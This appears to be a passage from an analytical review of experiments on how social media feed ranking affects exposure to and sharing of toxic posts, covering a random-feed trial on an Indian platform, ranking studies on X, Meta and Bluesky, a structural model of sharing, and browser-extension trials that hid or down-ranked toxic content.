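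The small rise in the sharing rate for toxic posts needn't mean that anyone searched for them either. Someone who forwards one angry political joke to the family group each week may do so whether the feed contains five such jokes or two. When the feed contains fewer, the person's shares per toxic view go up even though their habits haven't changed. Kalra is still right that we shouldn't expect a rule that cuts exposure by a quarter to cut sharing by a quarter.

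The size of this rise depends on the averaging method. The published 18% is the increase in the average of users' individual rates, which weights someone who saw two toxic posts the same as someone who saw 200. The overall rate, total toxic shares divided by total toxic views, rose by about 10%, which is the better figure for predicting how many toxic posts will leave the platform.

### What the random feed cost TipTop

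Kalra estimates that for every rupee of advertising revenue the platform lost, the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts. Her own inputs give a figure 100 times as high. TipTop charges advertisers 0.55 rupees (INR) per 1,000 impressions, and the average user viewed 35.5 fewer posts:

Revenue lost per user = 35.5 × 0.55 ÷ 1,000 ≈ INR 0.02

Toxic posts avoided per rupee = 5.02 ÷ 0.0195 ≈ 257

A rupee is 100 paise, so 2.5 is roughly the right number of toxic posts per paisa. Kalra's estimate for the whole platform doesn't contain the error. She puts the loss in the first month at about INR 4 million (roughly $48,000), which also works out to INR 0.02 for each of 200 million users.

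The error makes the reduction in toxic views look much more expensive than it was. On the corrected figures, TipTop lost about INR 0.004 in revenue for each toxic view avoided. Even if revenue had fallen by 35%, as time on the platform did, instead of 14%, the loss would have been less than INR 0.01 per toxic view avoided.

The calculation treats every post view as an advertising impression, although most posts are not advertisements, and it assumes that all 200 million users are as active as the regulars in the sample. Both assumptions exaggerate the loss in rupees. But TipTop would compare the loss with its income, and by the same method the average user brings in only about INR 0.14 a month. A company would resist giving up a seventh of its advertising revenue, even if each impression is worth little.

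The corrected figure is the one to cite for this experiment. The 2026 talk announcement repeats the 27% but doesn't mention revenue. Kalra's April 2026 CV still lists the study as a working paper, now titled *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behavior*.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

In other experiments, during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced personalised ranking with a chronological feed for some Facebook and Instagram users. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

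This result suggested to some readers that ranking has little political effect. Gauthier and colleagues tested that conclusion on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X already let people choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

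Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could measure the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off separately. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06* |
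| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02* |
| Conservative share of the accounts people follow | +0.17 | +0.01* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Switching ranking on moved people's views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back, probably because of the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and some people new to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. In the chronological feeds of people the researchers had moved to the ranked feed, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

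The asymmetry might instead come from differences between the two groups of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a wish to control what they see. A small sample probably doesn't explain the lack of effect when ranking was switched off, since that comparison involved three times as many people as the other one.

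An experiment that switches off ranking for existing users can therefore underestimate ranking's effect on them. A rule might have a larger effect on people who join after it starts, because they would choose whom to follow without the ranked feed's suggestions. This matters less on TipTop, where people follow few accounts. Kalra's survey of 8,387 users also found no difference in political attitudes after the random feed, although the published questions mostly concern redistribution and affirmative action.

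The published results from X group posts by their politics and the type of account, but give no figures for toxicity. They show that the mix of accounts changes along with the order of posts. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and only 11% in the ranked feed, while entertainment accounts wrote 42% in the chronological feed and 52% in the ranked feed. A person moved to the chronological feed would see fewer posts by activists but also less entertainment, and either change could affect how long they stay on X.

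### Feeds built by researchers on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team including William Brady and Eli Finkel used this to run an experiment during the 2024 presidential election, which *Nature* published in May 2026. According to Northwestern University (2026), they recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks:

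- an engagement-based feed, designed to resemble those of major platforms
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes as reducing the influence of the loudest users
- a feed in reverse chronological order

The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* reports an analysis of roughly 20 million posts. People saw less contentious content in the diversified and chronological feeds than in the engagement-based feed, and they had a positive experience with both.

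This can be consistent with the Indian experiment, in which people without personalised ranking used the platform much less, because enjoyment and time spent are different outcomes. Someone may like a calmer feed and still close it sooner.

The three Bluesky feeds also differ from TipTop's in what they replace. The researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, and a large company with years of data on each user could probably build one that is harder to leave. Users could therefore lose more by giving up such a feed than the Bluesky results suggest. But because the researchers built all the feeds, they had full knowledge of how each one chose its posts, which the Meta and X experiments lacked.

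The diversified feed is the most useful of the three for designing rules because it kept a form of ranking. Its results suggest that a platform can reduce hostile content without giving up ranking, by limiting how much a few extreme accounts dominate the feed.

### Random, chronological and default feeds

Even when researchers "switch off the algorithm", a feed still has to order posts somehow, and their choice of replacement can determine whether users see more or less toxic content. Suppose two people use a platform where 7% of all posts are toxic.

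Asha follows 16 polite accounts that each post once a day and 4 abusive ones that each post six times a day. She never engages with the abusive ones, so her personalised feed hides them. Ben follows only polite accounts but lingers on abusive posts by strangers, so his personalised feed recommends many of these posts.

| Toxic share of the feed | Personalised | Chronological | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
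| Asha | Low | 24 of 40 posts, or 60% | 7% |
| Ben | High | 0% | 7% |

Switching to a chronological feed greatly increases Asha's exposure to harmful content and ends Ben's, while a random feed brings both to the platform's average. An experiment that averaged over users like these could show a rise or a fall in exposure, depending on how many people resemble Asha. The result might not hold on another platform where people follow accounts for different reasons.

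The three kinds of feed therefore serve different purposes. Comparing a personalised feed with a random one shows what the platform's knowledge of each user adds. A chronological feed removes personalisation too, but it also removes recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, gives more space to accounts that post often, and retains any effect earlier recommendations had on whom people follow. The platform's default feed, which is the control in most of these experiments, shows what users would have seen if the company had changed nothing.

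That default can change during an experiment because companies keep adjusting their systems. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the ordinary Facebook feed in the Meta study included temporary emergency measures against misinformation after the election. A company that expects regulators to use a trial as evidence could also reduce harmful content in its default feed while the trial runs, which would make the alternative look less beneficial.

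None of these experiments closely matches the laws that give users a right to another feed. The feed of followed friends and creators that Australia proposed in September 2026 is most like the chronological feeds tested on X and Meta's platforms. A feed that shows everyone the same popular posts would satisfy the European rule. TipTop's random feed is a poor guide to the effects of such a feed because it favoured unpopular posts.

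The laws also leave the choice of feed to the user, while the experiments assigned it at random. Among participants, 24% already used X's chronological feed, so a substantial minority of users may choose one even when the ranked feed is the default. But these participants used X often and mostly for serious news, and TipTop's largest reductions in toxic exposure came from people whose past behaviour gave little sign that they would choose to switch.

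## Simulating rules that cannot be tried on a live platform

The experiment on TipTop tested a random feed, which few regulators would choose. Because TipTop would not single out toxic posts or the people who view the most of them, Kalra fitted a structural model to the experiment's data and used it to simulate other rules. The simulated results depend on the model's assumptions, some of which conflict with what happened in the experiment.

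### How users and the platform choose in the model

The model describes each user with three proportions:

- p is her taste, the toxic share of posts she would prefer. It never changes.
- q is the toxic share of her feed, which the platform chooses.
- s is the toxic share of the posts she shares, which she chooses.

When she decides what to share, she wants to follow her own taste but also to fit in with people like her. She judges what they find acceptable from her feed, because she knows that the platform tailors it to people like her. The weight she gives to the feed is θ (theta), a number from 0 to 1, and her own taste gets the rest. She chooses s to make this sum as small as possible:

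(1 − θ) × (log s − log p)² + θ × (log s − log q)²

The best compromise is a weighted average of log p and log q, which gives the sharing equation:

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

This makes θ the model's elasticity of sharing, which is the percentage change in the toxic proportion of what a user shares that follows a 1% change in the toxic proportion of what she sees. Suppose a user's taste and feed are both 10% toxic, and a rule halves the toxic proportion of her feed to 5%.

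| θ | Toxic share of what she shares afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she ignores the feed) | 10% | 0% |
| 0.16 | 8.95% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 29% |
| 1 (she follows the feed completely) | 5% | 50% |

Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so people would go on sharing nearly the same mix of posts after a large change in their feeds. (Her paper calls users with θ = 0 "mechanical" and gives them an elasticity of 1. By the sharing equation, their elasticity is 0.)

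The user also chooses how many posts to view and share. She enjoys viewing, finds sharing an effort and dislikes seeing many posts she wouldn't share. If the feed doesn't match her taste, nothing she shares can suit both her and her group. This makes sharing less rewarding, so she shares less and also views less:

Posts viewed = A − B × θ(1 − θ) × (log(q ÷ p))²

A is the number of posts she views when the feed matches her taste. B is larger the more the mismatch bothers her.

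The penalty for a mismatch is zero when q = p, so a platform that wants to maximise views gives each user exactly the toxic share she prefers. It would do the same if it wanted to maximise sharing.

### Estimating θ

Researchers cannot estimate θ from random assignment alone. Among users with the ordinary feed, q equals p, so people who share many toxic posts also see many, and either their taste or their feed could cause the sharing. Users with the random feed all get almost the same q, so their exposure hardly differs. The small differences may reflect people's moods, which affect both what they view and what they share. Comparing the two groups would help only if researchers knew each user's taste, which they cannot observe.

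Kalra gets around this by assuming that TipTop and its users were in a steady state before the experiment. In this steady state, the platform had already matched each feed to its user's taste, and each user would have kept sharing the same mix of posts if nothing had changed. Kalra can then infer a user's taste from the toxic share of that user's feed in December.

Suppose the random feed is 8% toxic, and in December one user's feed was 4% toxic and another's was 16%. If θ is 0.16, the toxic percentage of what the first user shares rises from 4% to 4.5%, and the second user's falls from 16% to 14.3%. If θ is 0, neither changes, and if θ is 1, both move to 8%. A stronger link between a user's December exposure and the later fall in her toxic sharing therefore indicates a larger θ.

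An ordinary regression on the 63,041 users with the random feed gives a θ of 0.10. This is probably too low, because what a user happened to view in December is a noisy measure of her taste. A chance run of toxic posts can make her taste look stronger than it is, and such noise weakens the measured link. To correct for this, Kalra split each user's December posts at random into two halves and used one half to predict the other. Chance runs in one half don't recur in the other, so what the halves share is closer to the user's real taste. The corrected estimate is 0.155, which she rounds to 0.16.

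The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.27, so halving toxic exposure could cut the toxic share of sharing by between 3% and 17%. Many users viewed or shared no toxic posts, and zero has no logarithm, so a second version of the regression uses plain proportions. In that version, halving exposure cuts the toxic share of sharing by 8%, compared with 10% in the logarithmic version.

The steady-state assumption is a bigger concern than either of these. Kalra tests it on users who kept the ordinary feed. If their habits were steady, each extra percentage point of toxic sharing in December should go with one extra point during the experiment. After correction for noise, the estimate is 0.82 points, and she concludes that the true value could be 1. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 0.998, which just excludes 1.

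A figure of 0.82 would mean that these users moved 18% of the way back towards the average although their feeds had not changed. If users with the random feed did the same, the estimate of the feed's influence would include this drift, which would be large enough to explain the whole 0.16. This comparison is rough because one regression starts from past sharing and the other from past viewing. Kalra also reports that the link between past viewing and later sharing looks different in the control group, which suggests that drift does not explain all of the estimate. Still, the true θ may well be lower than 0.16.

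The published averages for the control group don't look steady either. Toxic posts rose from 2.7% of the group's views in December to 7.4% in the first month of the experiment, but fell from 2.2% to 1.5% of what it shared. Part of the rise may come from a difference in measurement, since the 7.4% figure would be 3.0% with a toxicity threshold of 0.3.

### Why θ is so far below the experiment's ratio

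In the experiment, toxic views fell by 27% and toxic shares by 20%, a ratio of about 0.73. This is consistent with a θ of 0.16, because the ratio compares numbers of posts while θ compares proportions. Someone who uses the app less will view and share fewer toxic posts even if the toxic proportion of each stays the same, so reduced use affects the ratio but not θ.

A hypothetical user has θ = 0.16. A rule halves the toxic share of her feed, and she responds by using the platform 20% less.

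| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 200 | 160 | −20% |
| Toxic share of views | 10% | 5% | −50% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 20 | 8 | −60% |
| Posts shared | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| Toxic share of shares | 10% | 8.95% | −10% |
| Toxic posts shared | 2 | 1.43 | −28% |

The ratio for this user is 28 ÷ 60, or 0.47, about three times her θ. Her toxic sharing falls mostly because she shares less of everything.

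A regulator needs the fall in numbers to know how many toxic posts will leave the platform, and θ to know whether people's habits will change. In the experiment, the ratio was between about 0.7 and 0.8 in each of the three quintiles of users with the most toxic feeds. It was far above θ partly because all three groups also used the platform less.

### Randomising part of the feed

Kalra set the model's other constants so that, for users above and below the median exposure, it roughly reproduced the average numbers of posts viewed and shared and the proportion of shared posts that were toxic. She then simulated feeds that mix random posts with personalised ones.

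In these simulations, a rule can reduce toxic sharing because users disengage or because the feed influences them to share a smaller proportion of toxic posts. When 60% of the feed is random, heavy viewers of toxic posts share fewer of them, mainly because of the feed's influence. When 80% is random, they share even fewer, mainly because they disengage.

The switch happens because influence grows roughly in proportion to the change in the feed, while lost use grows with the square of that change. The next table applies the model's equations to a user whose taste is 16% toxic on a platform where the average is 8%.

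| Random part of the feed | Toxic share of her feed | Fall in the toxic share of what she shares | Lost use, compared with a fully random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 11.2% | 6% | 26% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 8% | 54% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 10% | 100% |

Raising the random share from 60% to 80% doubles the loss in platform use but increases the fall in the toxic share of what she shares by only about two percentage points. A regulator who wants to keep people on the platform would therefore choose the 60% rule.

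If a platform has already chosen the feed that maximises use, a slight change in either direction reduces use very little, just as a small step from the top of a rounded hill loses little height. This is probably the most useful idea in the model, and it doesn't depend on the exact equations. A company's warning that a full ban on personalisation would cut use by a third is therefore little help in estimating how much a mild penalty on toxic posts would reduce it.

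The model represents the feed as a single number, q. Adding random posts to a heavy viewer's feed is therefore the same rule as down-ranking the toxic posts in it, if both bring q to the same level. On a real platform the two rules are very different, because random posts also replace the songs, jokes and prayers that the user came for.

### Does the model fit the experiment?

The term θ(1 − θ) in the viewing equation is zero when θ is 0 or 1, so in both cases a user views just as many posts however badly the feed suits her. At θ = 0 she ignores any evidence in the feed about her group, and at θ = 1 she has no taste of her own for it to conflict with. Sharing causes her no discomfort in either case. Because discomfort about sharing is the only reason users leave in this model, it cannot represent someone who hates reading insults but never shares anything.

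The same feature leads to a wrong prediction. In the solved equations, a user views the same number of posts without sharing them on every feed, so a user who shares six fewer posts should also view six fewer. In the experiment, people with the random feed shared about six fewer posts but viewed 35 fewer, so most of the drop in viewing must have had another cause.

The penalty also reduces views by the same amount whether a user's toxic share is doubled or halved. The experiment tests this, because the random feed raised the toxic share for light viewers and lowered it for heavy ones. The predictions in the table below use the viewing equation, scaled to match the fall in viewing among the heaviest viewers. The toxic shares are averages of users' individual percentages, so they differ slightly from shares calculated from totals.

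| Toxic share of the feed in December | Toxic share, ordinary feed | Toxic share, random feed | Predicted change in posts viewed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 5.0% | 6.1% | −29 | +1 |
| Second | 6.0% | 6.4% | −3 | −15 |
| Middle | 7.0% | 6.7% | −1 | −53 |
| Fourth | 8.3% | 7.0% | −23 | −46 |
| Highest fifth | 10.8% | 7.8% | −76 (set to match) | −76 |

The model predicts that the lightest viewers would view about 29 fewer posts, but they viewed as many as before, and the confidence interval for the change excludes a fall of more than about 10. Kalra also gives a version of the model that uses plain differences instead of logarithms. It predicts a fall of about 10, which is closer to the observed result for these viewers.

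Neither version explains the middle fifth, who viewed 53 fewer posts although the toxic share of their feeds barely changed. Averages hide some differences within each group, so the true prediction for the middle fifth is somewhat larger than one post. A simpler explanation is that these users lost a feed that suited them for reasons other than toxicity. The only preference in the model is for toxic posts, so it attributes all lost use to the change in those posts. It therefore probably overstates how much use a platform would lose under a rule that moved only toxic posts.

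The sharing equation also predicts the wrong direction of change across all users. The average proportion of viewed content that was toxic fell from 7.4% to 6.8%, which should have slightly reduced the toxic proportion of what users shared, but that proportion rose from 1.5% to 1.7%. Among the heaviest viewers it fell from 2.7% to 2.4%, so the equation predicts the right direction for the users whom the simulated rules target.

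The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of Kalra's talk presents the simulations as showing the limits of "blanket algorithmic regulation". The simulations support doubts about rules that randomise everyone's feed, but are much weaker evidence against a rule that down-ranks toxic posts for everyone, because the model cannot separate the loss of toxic posts from the loss of everything else. The model also leaves out the people who make the posts, who may produce fewer toxic ones if those reach fewer people.

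### The case for and against targeting heavy viewers

Kalra also simulated random feeds only for users with an above-average taste for toxic posts. With θ at 0.16, these users share fewer toxic posts, and disengagement accounts for about 55% of the reduction. The reduction would be larger and come entirely from influence if θ were 1, and the rule would have no effect if θ were 0.

The argument for targeting doesn't need the model, because the experiment recorded how each fifth of users responded. On TipTop, users have little contact with one another, so each group would probably respond in much the same way if the others kept their usual feeds. Per 100 users a month, that gives:

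| Who gets the random feed | Toxic views avoided | Toxic shares avoided | Views of all posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 575 | 11 | 3,790 |
| The two fifths with the most toxic feeds | 557 | 9 | 2,440 |
| The fifth with the most toxic feeds | 371 | 5 | 1,530 |

(These figures assume that the fifths are exactly equal in size, and they are slightly higher than the published average for all users.) Targeting two-fifths of users achieves nearly all of the reduction in toxic views, and the loss of viewing is about a third smaller. It also leaves out the lightest viewers, who saw more toxic posts with the random feed.

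*Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025) supports a similar approach with a simulation that treats toxic behaviour like an infection. Its users differ in how easily they become toxic, and fitting moderation to their profiles reduced the number of toxic users and helped others recover. But the simulation allows recovery by design, whereas nobody's taste recovers in Kalra's model. Much of the benefit of targeting in Kalra's model comes from heavy viewers using the platform less. If those viewers go to another platform, the problem may move there with them.

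A platform would also find it hard to tell who the heavy viewers are. When Kalra split users' December posts into halves, someone whose toxic share was 10 percentage points above average in one half was typically only 5.7 points above average in the other. A strict cut-off based on a few weeks of viewing would therefore catch many people who had just had an unusual month. Classifier errors would lead to more mistakes, for example by counting people as heavy viewers because they follow accounts that write in African-American English.

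Heavy viewers also do only a minority of toxic sharing. With the ordinary feed, the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds viewed 34% of all the toxic posts that users saw but did 26% of the toxic sharing, so a rule aimed only at them would leave about three-quarters of that sharing untouched.

Down-ranking toxic posts for everyone avoids most of these problems. The platform doesn't need to identify users who prefer abusive posts, and the rule still affects heavy viewers most. If it halved everyone's toxic views, the heaviest fifth would see about 19 fewer toxic posts a month, almost the same reduction as under the random feed. The lightest fifth would see 5 fewer, whereas the random feed showed them 3 more. Targeting makes most sense for rules that randomise feeds, because these can increase the number of toxic posts that light viewers see.

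### If recommendations change what people want

All of Kalra's simulations assume that a user's taste stays the same however long a rule lasts. If people come to like what they are shown, a month-long experiment will miss much of a rule's effect.

A small extension of the model shows that a rule could reduce toxic sharing much more if a user's taste changes with her feed. Suppose that each month her new taste is 20% her original taste, 20% what her feed showed her and 60% her current taste. She originally prefers a feed that is 10% toxic, and a rule makes the platform show her half the toxic share she currently prefers. In the first month, her feed is 5% toxic, and her taste falls to 9%. The next month, her feed is 4.5% toxic, and her taste falls to 8.3%. It eventually settles at 6.7%. With θ at 0.16, the toxic fraction of the posts she shares ends up about 40% lower than before the rule,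 compared with 10% if her taste had stayed fixed. The weights in this example are invented, and nobody has estimated them for toxic posts.

Chee and colleagues use a similar rule for changing tastes in their model of harm. At each step, a user picks an item either from the platform's recommendations or from elsewhere, where harmful items also exist, and her taste moves towards that item. They tested several ways of recommending films, using data on 100 users and the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if its parental guide on IMDb, a film website, had a "severe" rating for violence, sex, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes.

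| How the platform recommends | Action: user accepts | Action: user picks a harmful film | Science fiction: user accepts | Science fiction: user picks a harmful film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for its effect on tastes | 81% | 5.5% | 81% | 3.7% |
| Treats tastes as fixed | 78% | 7.1% | 75% | 5.4% |
| Picks at random | 49% | 16.2% | 39% | 12.9% |

In Kalra's model, a rule that reduces toxic exposure always reduces engagement too. In this model, a platform that allowed for changing tastes had more engagement and less harm, because it led users towards films they came to like and that had little in common with the harmful ones. A regulator who believes this model would ask platforms to measure success over a long period and might expect less resistance to the rule.

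The two studies also give opposite advice on random feeds. On TipTop, a random feed reduced toxic exposure, but in the film simulation random recommendations were the worst choice for both engagement and harm. The results differ mainly because the models put harmful material in different places. In the film simulation, it exists only outside the recommendations, so dull recommendations push users towards it. Kalra's model puts it in the feed and ignores other platforms. Real users can find it in both places, so a random feed may reduce what they see on one platform while giving them more reason to look elsewhere.

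Updating the feed as tastes change does not solve the problem. Chee and colleagues consider a platform that finds the best feed for users' current tastes, waits for those tastes to settle, and repeats. They prove that this method can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. In each round the platform treats tastes as fixed, and when tastes are fixed, a penalty for harm does not change which feed it chooses. A company that regularly retrains its recommender system on new data could make the same mistake, even if its objective includes a large penalty for harm.

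Users may also notice that a feed is changing their opinions. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who always clicks on recommendations drifts away from her original opinion, while one who gradually reduces her use drifts back to it. If she keeps reducing her use, she eventually quits the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies a milder strategy, where the user cuts back when her opinions have moved too far. This makes her better off if she cares enough about keeping her own views, even though she consumes less.

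Lost engagement has a different meaning in these models than in Kalra's model, where people use a platform less because the feed suits them worse, so a fall in use is a sign that they are worse off. A user who is protecting herself from a feed may benefit from using it less, and a regulator might help her with tools for limiting use instead of changing the ranking.

The evidence on whether feeds change tastes is mixed. The TipTop survey found no difference in political attitudes, and it was large enough to rule out a difference of about 5 percentage points. This is consistent with tastes being fixed, although most of the published questions were not about hostility to Muslims. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that 11.7% of people who were moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Following an account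 affects later feeds much as a change in taste would, even if the person's underlying preferences stay the same.

The Bluesky experiment offers some support for the idea that people learn norms from their feeds. Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed made users worse at perceiving social norms. In Kalra's model, the feed affects sharing only through such perceptions, but a change in perception does not necessarily change what people share.

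TipTop's data could provide a more direct test of whether tastes are fixed. The random feed ended in December 2023, and Kalra collected records of users' activity until March 2024. If tastes are fixed, people who had spent almost eleven months with the random feed should have gone back to sharing their old mix of posts once personalised ranking returned. If the heaviest viewers of toxic posts instead kept sharing fewer of them than similar users in the control group, the random feed probably changed what they wanted, and the simulations understate what a lasting rule could do.

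## Measuring what happens when toxic posts are hidden or moved down

The TipTop experiment changed nearly every post in the feed. Three American experiments with browser extensions come closer to showing what a platform would lose by hiding or moving down only toxic posts, because the extensions hid or moved posts based on their content. The losses were much smaller than TipTop's 35% fall in time spent, and one of the experiments found a gain on X.

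### Hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

In July 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements. The researchers told them only that the extension might improve their experience of social media. For the first two weeks, it only recorded what they saw. Then, without notice, it removed posts, comments and replies with a toxicity score above 0.3 from the feeds of 391 participants for six weeks. The next post moved up to fill the space, usually within half a second. The other 351 people kept their ordinary feeds.

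During those six weeks, the average toxicity score of what people saw was 0.017 in the treated group and 0.063 in the control group, or 73% lower in the treated group. The platforms kept offering both groups equally toxic posts, so their recommender systems apparently didn't react to the extension. About 40% of participants' Facebook and Twitter use was on phones, where the extension didn't work. When phone use is included, the extension removed about 4.4% of what they would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

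| Change per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active minutes | −1.3 (−9%) | −0.4 (−1%)* | −0.6 (−7%) |
| Posts and comments offered | −16.5 (−23%) | +0.2 (0%)* | −1.9 (−5%)* |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%)* | Not measured |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.04 (−19%) | −0.06 (−20%) | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (−24%) | −0.6 (−13%) | Not measured |
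| Likes, posts and reposts | −0.5 (−10%)* | +0.5 (+4%)* | +0.2 (+36%)* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Posts "offered" include the ones that the extension hid, so hiding posts can't by itself have caused the falls in that row.

On Facebook, the number of advertisements users saw fell three times as much as the time they spent. Facebook places advertisements between the posts in its feed, so how many a person sees depends on how far they scroll. A regulator who asks a company only about time spent could therefore badly underestimate the lost revenue. At 2022 American prices of $6.72 per thousand advertisements on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter, the loss was about 1.5 cents per user per day on Facebook and a tenth of a cent on Twitter.

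People opened fewer comment sections, but there was no clear change in how much they liked and posted. Toxic posts seem to attract attention more than public approval. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 Americans supports this. Participants had to type out two posts, and the researchers randomly varied whether the second was toxic. One toxic version declared hatred of a racial group, while its mild counterpart declared hatred of Mondays. The other toxic version contained a swear word. Participants could open the comments below the post, but earned nothing by doing so. On average 34% opened them, and the toxic versions raised this by 6 percentage points. The effect was 9 points for the hateful post and 3 points for the one with the swear word, though the 3-point effect could be due to chance.

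Toxic posts also drew more clicks in the survey, which had no personalised feed. This helps to rule out another explanation for the lost engagement, that removing any posts would worsen a feed the platform has tuned to hold people's attention. The extension also did not simply remove politics. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues sorted what people saw into 26 topics, only the shares of personal finance and of film and television changed significantly, and both rose slightly.

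The size of the loss is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers combined their measures of engagement into one index, which fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Their main method for calculating uncertainty gets much of its precision from having many days of data on each person. Under a common alternative that groups each person's days together, the fall in the index was significant only at the 10% level, although the fall on Facebook remained significant at 5%. Engagement fell most among people who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment, as on TipTop.

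### Is toxicity contagious?

Participants' own posts and comments became less toxic, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. Their average toxicity score fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. It did not clearly change on YouTube, where participants wrote few comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious, meaning that people who read more of it also write more of it.

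People who see fewer toxic posts may write fewer themselves because they copy the tone of what they read, or because they have fewer insults to answer. A calmer feed may also change what they consider acceptable. To test this last possibility, the researchers asked participants to rate the toxicity of seven posts after the experiment, and found no significant difference between the groups. Only about half the participants answered, so the survey could have missed a small change.

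People's beliefs about others may change more easily than their own standards. Northwestern University reports that users with the engagement-based feed in the Bluesky experiment underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. People who think others don't mind insults have less reason to avoid insulting someone.

Kalra's sharing equation allows a rough comparison between this effect and the one on TipTop. If the toxicity of the feed falls by 73% and the toxicity of what people write falls by 25–30%, θ is between 0.22 and 0.27. This is higher than Kalra's estimate of 0.16, but close to the top of her confidence interval. The true figure for the American users may be higher still, because they still saw toxic posts on their phones, so their total exposure fell by less than 73%. However, writing an insult takes more effort than forwarding one, and the American study measured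 average scores while Kalra counted posts above a threshold. In both studies, people's own behaviour changed much less than their feeds did.

### Moving hostile political posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts instead of hiding them, and chose them for partisan hostility instead of rudeness. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. A calmly worded case for jailing the other party's leaders could therefore count as hostile, but an obscene remark about a referee would not.

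The researchers ran two trials on X in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people in total. In the first (727 participants), the extension moved hostile posts so far down that the treated group saw them only after a lot of scrolling. In the second (529 participants), it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each trial had three days of ordinary use, then seven days with the altered feeds.

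| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Feelings moved in opposite directions in the two trials, which is reassuring, though both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. The effects on warmth were about the same size, even though one trial changed exposure four times as much as the other. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that the effect on attitudes grows in proportion to the number of posts moved. In short surveys inside the feed, people whose hostile posts were moved down reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. These differences were no longer significant in the survey after the trial.

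Engagement fell slightly in the first trial, published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, participants whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The pattern was much the same on Facebook in 2022, where people also scrolled less.

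The trial may have understated the loss. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X every day, and The Decoder's article *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants received $20 for taking part. Some people who found the calmer feed dull may therefore have kept opening it.

An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the size of the effect on attitudes, because the experiment took place during a heated election campaign, among people whose feeds contained a lot of politics, and measured only short-term effects. Before the change, 32% of the posts participants saw were political and about 11% were hostile. The same rule would move far fewer posts in feeds with little political content.

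### Five altered feeds on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge from September 2024 to February 2025. It was much longer and larger, with 9,386 participants. Only one of its five altered feeds deliberately moved toxic posts down. The table shows how each feed affected daily minutes and polarisation, measured by an index of how much better people feel about their own party, and about having friends in it, than about the other party.

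| Altered feed | Facebook minutes | X minutes | Reddit minutes | Polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.042 |
| Bridging posts up | −0.30* | +0.15* | −0.19* | −0.015* |
| News added | −0.38 | +0.19* | −0.04* | −0.044 |
| Political posts replaced with some that challenge stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14* | −0.020* |
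| Political posts replaced with some that both parties would value | +0.06* | −0.51 | +0.01* | −0.011* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

With the feed that moved toxic posts down, time spent fell 7% on Facebook and 12% on Reddit, and rose 16% on X.

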